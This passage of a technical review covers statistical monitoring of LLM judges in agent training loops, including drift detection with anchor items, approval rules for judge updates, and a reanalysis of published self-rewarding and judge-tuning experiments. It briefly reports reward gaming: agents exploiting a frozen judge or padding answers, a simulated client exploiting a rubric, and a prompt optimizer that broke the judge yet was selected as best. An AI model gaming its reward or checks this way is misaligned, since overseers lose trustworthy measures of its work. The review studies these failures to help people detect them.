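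To avoid bias, the method gives more weight to labels that it was less likely to request. Suppose it predicts a 60% chance that an item is a match and has a 25% chance of sending that item to people. If it doesn't send the item, the item counts as 0.6. If it does and people label the item a mismatch, the item counts as 0.6 + (0 − 0.6) / 0.25, or −1.8. The average over both possibilities is 0.25 × (−1.8) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0, the correct value for a mismatch. A poor prediction therefore makes the estimate noisier but not biased.

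Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with people about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. For an interval 7 points wide, it needed about 1,970 labels, while the simple confidence sequence above would need roughly 2,600. A team that fixed its sample size in advance and checked the result once would need only about 740 labels for the 7-point interval, without any help from other models. The option to stop at any time is therefore worth the extra labels only if the team will use it.

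In simulations, sending people the items the cheap models disagreed on worked markedly worse than sending them items chosen at random. The value of a human label depends on how unpredictable it is, and models can disagree about an item that people find easy.

The method assumes that the items keep coming from the same population and that the human labels contain no errors. The experiment met the first condition by drawing items at random from a fixed collection. An agent's attempts don't keep coming from the same population during training, so a team would need a separate interval for each version it wants to check. At 47 minutes per computer-use attempt, 1,970 labels would take more than 1,500 hours per version.

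### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If the average reward falls after the judge has changed, the team has to find out whether the agent got worse or the judge got stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tests a method for the same problem in products already in use. The main monitor checks for falling quality by having a strong judge score a sample of the product's outputs. A second monitor has the same judge re-score fixed, human-labeled items, called anchors, and runs an e-process on the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. Because the anchors never change, a shift in this gap points to a change in the judge.

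The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a set number of outputs after it. This grace period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may trigger the main alarm first. If only the main alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes after the grace period, the method attributes the change to the product.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 outputs from two public datasets and changed the judge after the 300th output. Li either replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores, or instructed the original model to grade more strictly. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth output.

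| Change to the judge | Dataset | Detected | Median delay (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Assistant replies | 60 of 60 runs | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | 50 of 60 runs | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | Assistant replies | 120 of 120 runs | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 120 of 120 runs | 205 |

In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product also got worse. With a grace period of 300 outputs, the method correctly reported a change in the judge in 110 of the 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 on summaries. When both the judge and the product have changed, the method is designed to report only the judge, because the main monitor can't be trusted until someone has dealt with the change in the judge.

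When nothing had changed, the anchor monitor raised a false alarm in 3% of runs. An ordinary significance test, rerun on a moving window after each new anchor score, raised one in 75% of runs on assistant replies and 67% of runs on summaries.

The method needs many anchors, and the judge has to re-score them often. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, the method detected the new model in only 7% of runs. In another test, with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores and a short grace period, this setup wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

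A training team can detect such changes faster because each round re-scores the whole gold set at once. A delay of 498 outputs corresponds to about 100 re-scored anchors, so the team could expect to see a similar shift in the first round after it happened.

Li's method needs two changes for this use. First, it tracks the average gap, which can stay the same while individual scores change. When scoring the correctness of assistant replies, the new model matched the old one's score only 70% of the time, but the average moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An e-process on matches and mismatches, like the one above, would catch errors that cancel out in the average. Second, the main monitor detects only falling scores, but in training, a judge that has become too lenient is at least as worrying.

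The 5% or 10% limit on false alarms also applies only to whether the judge has changed on the 200 anchors, because Li's test draws repeatedly from those same items. It doesn't account for the chance that other items would have given a different result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on research proposals. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 anchors but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, where the difference could have been chance. Li's method also assumes that the human labels remain a valid standard, and it has less power to detect a judge that changed on only one kind of item.

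### Which earlier judge to compare with

Comparing each judge with the previous one can miss a slow decline, as in the earlier example of ten one-point drops. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study this problem in medical software that its makers keep updating. They simulated approval rules that accept an update if it loses no more than five points on either sensitivity or specificity and improves at least one of them.

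In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell switched each time. A rule that compared each update with only the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented this.

Comparing each update only with the first version can miss later declines. In a second simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This rule performed about as badly as approving every update, because even an update much worse than the version before it was still better than the original. A judge that rises from 80% to 88% agreement and then falls to 82% would pass the same kind of check.

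A training team should therefore compare each new judge with the first one and with the best one so far, and replace the best one only when a new judge is significantly better. If the team picks the highest of twenty measured rates, it will probably pick a judge whose rate on these items was high partly by chance, and the next judge will seem worse.

Comparisons with the first judge also become less precise over time, because more verdicts differ from it. If the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%, the smallest drop that can be reliably detected with 312 items rises from about five points to about seven.

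The rules from Feng and colleagues also reject an update unless the data show that it is acceptable, whereas an alarm accepts every update until the data show harm. The difference is large with a small gold set, since almost any judge will avoid an alarm on 50 items. A team could apply the same approach by accepting a retrained judge only if the data rule out a five-point drop. With 312 items and a flip rate of 10%, a retrained judge as good as the previous one would pass this test about 87% of the time.

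### Setting the threshold from the costs

The usual 5% level has nothing to do with what a mistake costs. Let π be the probability, before looking at the data, that the judge has become worse. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / π × cost of stopping a sound run / cost of continuing a bad one

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are if agreement has dropped than if it hasn't. In the betting example, the team's wealth equals this ratio for a drop in agreement from 80% to 70%.

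Suppose π is 5%. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 19, close to the $20 used above. If a needless stop costs $1,000 and continuing with a bad judge costs $10,000, the threshold is 1.9, and the team should have stopped at iteration 20 instead of 25. With a threshold of 1.9, up to 53% of sound runs could have a false alarm, but each false alarm would cost only a tenth as much as continuing with a bad judge.

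Even at $26, the probability that agreement had really dropped to 70% would be only about 58%, because such a drop was unlikely to begin with. Two thresholds make sense, a low one for starting cheap checks and a higher one for stopping the run. The two costs and π are guesses, so the team should try several values. It should also choose the thresholds before training, when nobody is attached to a promising run yet.

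The required agreement rate should also be set somewhat below the rate measured at the start. If the judge matched 80% of 300 labels at the start, its true rate could easily be 76%, and a bet against 80% would then eventually raise an alarm even if the judge had not gotten worse. Partly for this reason, Li's main monitor tests whether quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

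### After an alarm

The cheapest check is to run the judge again. Scoring 300 items five times with each judge, old and new, takes 3,000 calls, or about $39 at the price Yang and colleagues paid. If the drop disappears when the scores are averaged, it came from the judge's randomness. If it remains, the choice of items could still be the cause. The team should also check the log for changes to the prompt, settings or model version, since undoing one may solve the problem.

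Next, someone should read the flipped items. If most come from one website or involve the same false claim, the team knows what to fix. For judges that give scores, Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change that need different responses.

A judge may stop telling outputs apart. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Such scores would give almost no training signal to a loop that compares attempts at the same task, so the team should not use this judge.

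A new version of a judge may also rank outputs differently from the old one. The newer Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula for converting old scores into new ones can undo a change in order, so Zhang and Yang recommend keeping the old judge or rescoring everything with the new one. They also ran each version twice to distinguish such changes from noise. For Gemma and Qwen, the rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.82 between two runs of the same version, and 0.51 and 0.61 between versions.

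If a judge has mainly become stricter or more lenient overall, as with Qwen, developers can adjust its scores or the pass mark. This corrects the average but not individual scores. A linear adjustment removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. Zhang and Yang can sort a change into one of these groups with about 200 judge calls, but they chose their cutoffs by convention after seeing part of the data, so borderline cases need a larger check.

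If the flips are inconclusive, or if there are none because the judge is frozen, the team needs fresh labels. Scoring old and new items with both judges, as described earlier, shows whether the judge or the agent's outputs changed.

Restoring an earlier judge helps only if retraining caused the problem. The agent will also have learned from the bad rewards, so the team should usually return to an agent version from before the drop. If the agent has instead learned to exploit a frozen judge, there is no better version of the judge to restore. The team then has to correct or replace the judge and test the new one on human-labeled items that were not used in the correction.

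## What published training loops show

A few papers on training loops report how often the judge agreed with human labels at more than one iteration. They usually give a percentage for each iteration, without a margin of error or a count of changed verdicts. Most of the changes from one iteration to the next are smaller than the margins of error estimated from the set sizes.

### Small gains in a self-rewarding model

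In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to both answer prompts and judge answers. They tested each version's judging on prompts from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to a prompt and ranked them. Each version scored the answers out of five, and the researchers compared its scores with the human ranking.

| | Before training as a judge | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
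|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The evaluation data contain 541 examples. If each example is one answer to score, the average of 2.85 answers per prompt implies about 190 prompts. These would give at least 510 pairs of answers. A reasonable estimate is 550, because prompts with four or more answers add pairs.

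With 550 independent pairs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between two such accuracies, measured on separate sets, has a standard error of 2.4 points. The gains of 1.7 and 1.3 points between iterations are both smaller than that. Even the total rise of 3.0 points is only 1.25 standard errors (p-value about 0.21).

All three versions scored the same pairs, but a paired test isn't possible without a count of the pairs whose match status changed, which is missing. In such a test, the total rise would be significant if fewer than about 70 pairs (13%) had changed, the first gain only if fewer than 23 (4%) had, and the second only if fewer than 14 (2%) had. The limits for the two separate gains are below the 6% to 9% of verdicts that changed when Sun and colleagues reran a judge. Pairs from the same prompt also share answers, so 550 pairs contain less information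 than 550 independent items.

By contrast, the gain from 65.1% to 78.7% is about five standard errors. It came before any self-rewarding, when the model learned from 1,630 example judgments that the researchers chose because they matched human rankings.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the judge often gave several answers the same score. Most prompts have only a few answers, so random rankings without ties would match the whole human order for at least 22% of prompts, but the judge's rankings matched it for only 13% to 14%. Without ties, a Kendall's τ between 0.25 and 0.32 would also mean that 63% to 66% of pairs were in the right order, far below the reported 80%. The pairwise accuracy therefore probably excludes tied pairs or gives credit for them. If it excludes them, it is based on fewer than 550 pairs and is less certain than estimated above.

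The row most relevant to training is the share of top-scored answers that people also ranked first, because the model learns to imitate its highest-scored answers. People ranked about 190 of the 541 answers first, so choosing at random would give 35%. The judge's 41.5% to 44.3% is not much better. Even if all 541 answers had counted toward this figure, a change between iterations would have a standard error of about three points, so the rise and the later fall could both be noise.

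The items in this set were also fixed and written by people, while the agent's own answers more than doubled in length between the first and third iterations. A judge that increasingly favored long answers could have kept its accuracy on this set while rewarding padding in training. Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the agent's answers with a baseline's on 50 prompts, and later versions did better. This comparison doesn't test the judge. It supports the claim that the agent improved, although the raters were the researchers themselves.

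### A dip, a rise and a fall in a meta-rewarding model

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the method to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and added training for the judge. In the first two of four iterations, the model compared pairs of its own judgments and learned to prefer the better one. The last two iterations trained only its answers, but the judge still changed because the same weights produce both answers and judgments.

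The researchers tested the judge on 190 Open Assistant prompts with 580 ranked answers, which form roughly 650 pairs. They averaged 11 judgments for each answer. For comparison, they ran a second loop without training the judge.

| | Before the loop | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Agreement without ties | 64.6% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
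| Implied share of ties | 10% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Agreement in the loop without judge training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

The paper does not give the shares of ties, but they follow from the first two rows if a tie counts as half a match, as it does elsewhere in the paper:

share of ties = (agreement without ties − agreement) / (agreement without ties − 0.5)

The rise from 57.7% to 66.6% is the largest change. In an unpaired test that treats the 650 pairs as independent, it is 3.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.001. If the pairs from one prompt contained no more information than a single pair, the p-value would be about 0.07. The correct p-value is somewhere in between, so the rise is probably real.

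However, much of the rise seems to reflect a change in how often the judge gave ties. The judge from iteration 1 tied about a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the other versions. Without ties, the rise is 6.4 points, with a p-value of about 0.04 even if the pairs are treated as independent. The paper offers a likely reason for the change. Training pushed the judge's scores toward the maximum of 5, but the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which helped it separate good answers, although its instructions asked for whole points.

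The rise also starts from the lowest of five values and ends at the highest, which exaggerates the improvement. Agreement was 63.2% before the loop and 63.0% at the end, so there is no sign of a lasting gain.

The fall of 3.7 points from iteration 2 to iteration 4 is weaker evidence. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.16 if the pairs are treated as independent and 0.45 if each prompt counts once. A paired test could still find the fall significant if fewer than about 150 of the 650 pairs had changed. The loop without judge training also fell at iteration 3, by 3.9 points. This suggests that the judge training had little to do with the fall, although it is not an independent replication because both loops used the same prompts.

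*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the fall to distribution shift, because the judge was trained on the model's answers but tested on answers written by people. If so, the judge should have held up better on the model's own answers. The paper also reports a test on 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, with GPT-4's preferences as labels. Agreement rose from 55.1% at iteration 2 to 57.4% at iteration 4. The rise fits the explanation, but its standard error is more than five points, and the labels are not human.

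The agent's win rate on a public benchmark scored by GPT-4 rose in every iteration, from 27.9% to 39.4%, including the two in which the judge agreed less with people. As in the reward model experiments described earlier, agreement with people on a set of other outputs was a poor guide to the agent's progress.

### Falling agreement with a frozen judge

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked a frozen judge on fresh items. They trained a coach in motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. A second model played the client and learned to make the coach's job harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 on three qualities, including empathy. The coach learned from pairs of replies in which one was at least as good as the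 other on all three qualities and better on at least one.

At four of the 13 iterations, a trained practitioner compared 20 pairs of replies. The practitioner used the judge's rubric and saw the replies in random order, without knowing the iteration, the judge's scores or which reply the judge preferred.

| Iteration | Pairs on which practitioner and judge agreed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68% to 99% |
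| 6 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56% to 94% |
| 9 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 41% to 85% |
| 12 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 51% to 91% |

The fall from 18 to 13 is weak evidence of a real decline. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.13, even though this is the largest difference among six possible comparisons between iterations. A test for a steady trend across all four iterations gives about 0.15. Detecting a real fall from 90% to 65% with 80% power would take about 40 pairs per iteration, twice as many as the practitioner compared. With 20 pairs, the rate would have to fall to about 54% to be detected that reliably.

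Long and colleagues suggest that the pairs became harder to compare. Early in training, one reply often contained a clear mistake, such as unwanted advice. Later, both replies were usually competent and differed only in timing or phrasing. Agreement could plausibly have fallen for this reason without the judge getting worse. They attribute the partial recovery at iteration 12 to another change in the client's behavior, which may have brought back clearer mistakes. But the recovery is only two pairs, so chance alone could explain it.

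If small differences caused the disagreements, agreement should be higher on pairs with larger gaps between the judge's scores. In the published results, the practitioner agreed with the judge on 31 of the 40 pairs with the largest gaps (ten per iteration) and on 31 of the other 40. This doesn't support that explanation, but the test is weak because all 80 pairs had large gaps.

Other explanations also fit the data. The judge ranked each reply partly by how it scored the simulated conversation that followed, which the practitioner never saw. As the coach stopped making obvious mistakes, more of the difference between two replies' scores may have come from those later turns.

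The client may also have exploited the rubric, which limits how highly a coach can score for encouraging change while the client is emotional. In a test with the original coach, 13.5% of turns were emotional with the client before training, compared with 82.5% with the client from iteration 8. The pairs at iteration 9, where agreement was lowest, came from conversations with the iteration 8 client. A practitioner who applied the limit less strictly than the judge would disagree with it more often in such conversations.

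Labels from a second practitioner would have helped to show whether the pairs had become harder or the judge less reliable.

Another limitation is that the researchers selected the 20 training pairs from each iteration with the largest gaps in the judge's scores. The overall agreement of 77.5% (62 of 80) therefore applies to the judge's most confident preferences. Agreement would probably be lower on a random sample of the pairs the coach learned from. A random sample would also have made the iterations easier to compare.

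The coach's average rating rose from 2.80 at iteration 1 to 4.25 at iteration 12, but the same judge gave these ratings, so they can't be used to check the judge.

### Tuning a judge on its own test set

Gains are much larger when developers use the labeled items to improve the judge. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), the TaoLive AIGC LLM Team built a digital host that answers viewers' questions in live shopping streams. The team checked a panel of three judge models against 482 human-labeled interactions. It studied the disagreements, revised the panel's rubric, tools and voting, and tested the panel again on the same interactions. Over six versions, the panel's agreement with the human labels on whether replies were accurate rose from 81.5% to 90.5%.

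That is a gain of 43 matches, about four standard errors even in an unpaired test. The new panel almost certainly does better on these 482 interactions, but some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. The first version's judgments differed from people's on 89 interactions, and the TaoLive team made each revision in response to such differences. The team targeted recurring types of error instead of individual replies, which makes it more likely that the gain will carry over. Labeling about 385 new interactions would show the panel's real agreement rate to within three points.

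As in Eshuijs and colleagues' study, people checked a different judge from the one used to train the agent. They checked the panel that scored the finished agent, while a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, supplied the training rewards.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports a similar effort with a smaller set. A judge rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi revised the judge's prompt over six rounds.

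| Round | Main change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added checking steps | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

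Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric didn't help, but making the judge give its reasons first did. The second claim is plausible, and the mean absolute error also improved, but the exact matches are weak evidence for it. Round 6 had five more matches than round 5. Even if it lost none of round 5's matches, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. Round 6 had only three more matches than the original rubric, which gives a p-value of at least 0.25. Wahi also cautions against treating any of the paper's results as statistically significant.

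Choosing the best of several versions adds to the problem. If all six prompts were equally good and any two differed in match status on a fifth of the directories, the luckiest would score about 5.5 points above the average of the six. Round 6 scored 5.9 points above that average. With 482 items, the same calculation gives 1.8 points, so picking a lucky version would explain little of the TaoLive panel's nine-point gain, though fitting the rules to known errors could explain more.

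The directories also show how misleading agreement on a tuning set can be. A judge prompt that Wahi had tuned on 15 of them matched the labels for 80% of those 15 but only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include the 15, it matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p is about 0.02). But engineers had scored only those 15. A model that Wahi had calibrated to the engineers' scores labeled the rest, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in labeling.

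An optimizer can improve agreement by breaking the judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model rewriting the judge's prompt replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. This was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken prompt as the best one, and the problem went unnoticed until a person read it. A rank correlation would have exposed the problem immediately, since identical scores contain no ranking.

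To tune prompts that guide agents, Wahi splits the test cases once, at the start, into a tuning set and a held-out set. The models that revise the prompt see only the tuning cases, and the coordinating program uses only the overall pass rate from the held-out set. The same rule would work for a judge's gold set, but it conflicts with the advice to read the flipped items after an alarm. Once developers have used those items to correct the judge, they should move them to the tuning set and replace them in the gold set.

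The held-out set also has to be large enough. In Wahi's largest suite, revising an agent's prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalized, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more passing cases.

### Public benchmarks and labels from other models

Some loops retrain the judge without collecting new human labels. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), one model invents tasks, a second answers them, and a judge scores the answers. After each iteration, the judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. Some pairs contain an answer from the model trained to answer tasks and one from the model trained to invent them. Others contain an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks and one written in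 a single attempt.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in these pairs. For the first type, Claude chose the supposedly better answer 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models did poorly. For the second type, Claude chose the supposedly better answer only 21.1% of the time at iteration 1, but more than half the time from iteration 4 onward. If Claude's choices were right, most of the second-type pairs used to train the judge in the first three iterations had the worse answer marked as the better one.

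These figures measure the quality of the judge's training data, not how often its verdicts are right. Chu and colleagues also report that the judge itself improved on RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models. In a separate comparison, agents trained with a frozen judge kept up with those trained with the retrained judge for three iterations and then stopped improving, while the latter improved through all ten. This suggests that retraining made the judge more useful, but neither result measures how often the judge agreed with people about the current agent's answers.

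A public benchmark can provide many more labels than most teams could collect. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained a judge of answers about images over four iterations, without training an agent. They tested it on Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs with labels from experts or from known correct answers. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.9%, about four standard errors in an unpaired test. Individual iterations changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points, so some of those changes are uncertain even with this many pairs.

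On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, accuracy started at 38.3% and was 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and 53.8% after iterations 1 to 4. Most of the dip at iteration 3 came from questions about hallucinations, where accuracy fell by ten points and then largely recovered. Despite the higher averages, safety accuracy on the first benchmark barely changed, from 31.7% at the start to 32.9% at the end.

Lin and colleagues decided when to stop training using the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, so those benchmarks were not fully held out. Stopping when the score is high favors a version of the model that scored well partly by chance, although this bias is small compared with the total gains.

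The table compares the evidence from all these loops. Its intervals treat items as independent, so they are too narrow for the two Open Assistant sets.

| Loop | Items | Labels per item | Fixed or fresh | Last agreement rate (95% interval) | Human ceiling reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | About 550 pairs (estimate) | One human ranking per prompt | Fixed | 81.7% (78% to 85%) | No |
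| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | About 650 pairs (estimate) | One human ranking per prompt | Fixed | 63.0% (59% to 67%) | No |
| Long and colleagues | 20 pairs per sampled iteration | One practitioner | Fresh | 75% (51% to 91%) | No |
| The TaoLive team | 482 interactions | Labels from a team of three annotators | Fixed, used for tuning | 90.5% (88% to 93%) | No |
| Wahi | 54 directories | Consensus of engineers for 15, a model for 39 | Fixed, used for tuning | 51.9% (38% to 66%) | No |
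| Chu and colleagues | Training pairs from each iteration | No human labels, one model | Fresh | None with people | No |
| Lin and colleagues | 5,211 pairs | One benchmark label | Fixed, used to decide when to stop | 53.9% (53% to 55%) | No |
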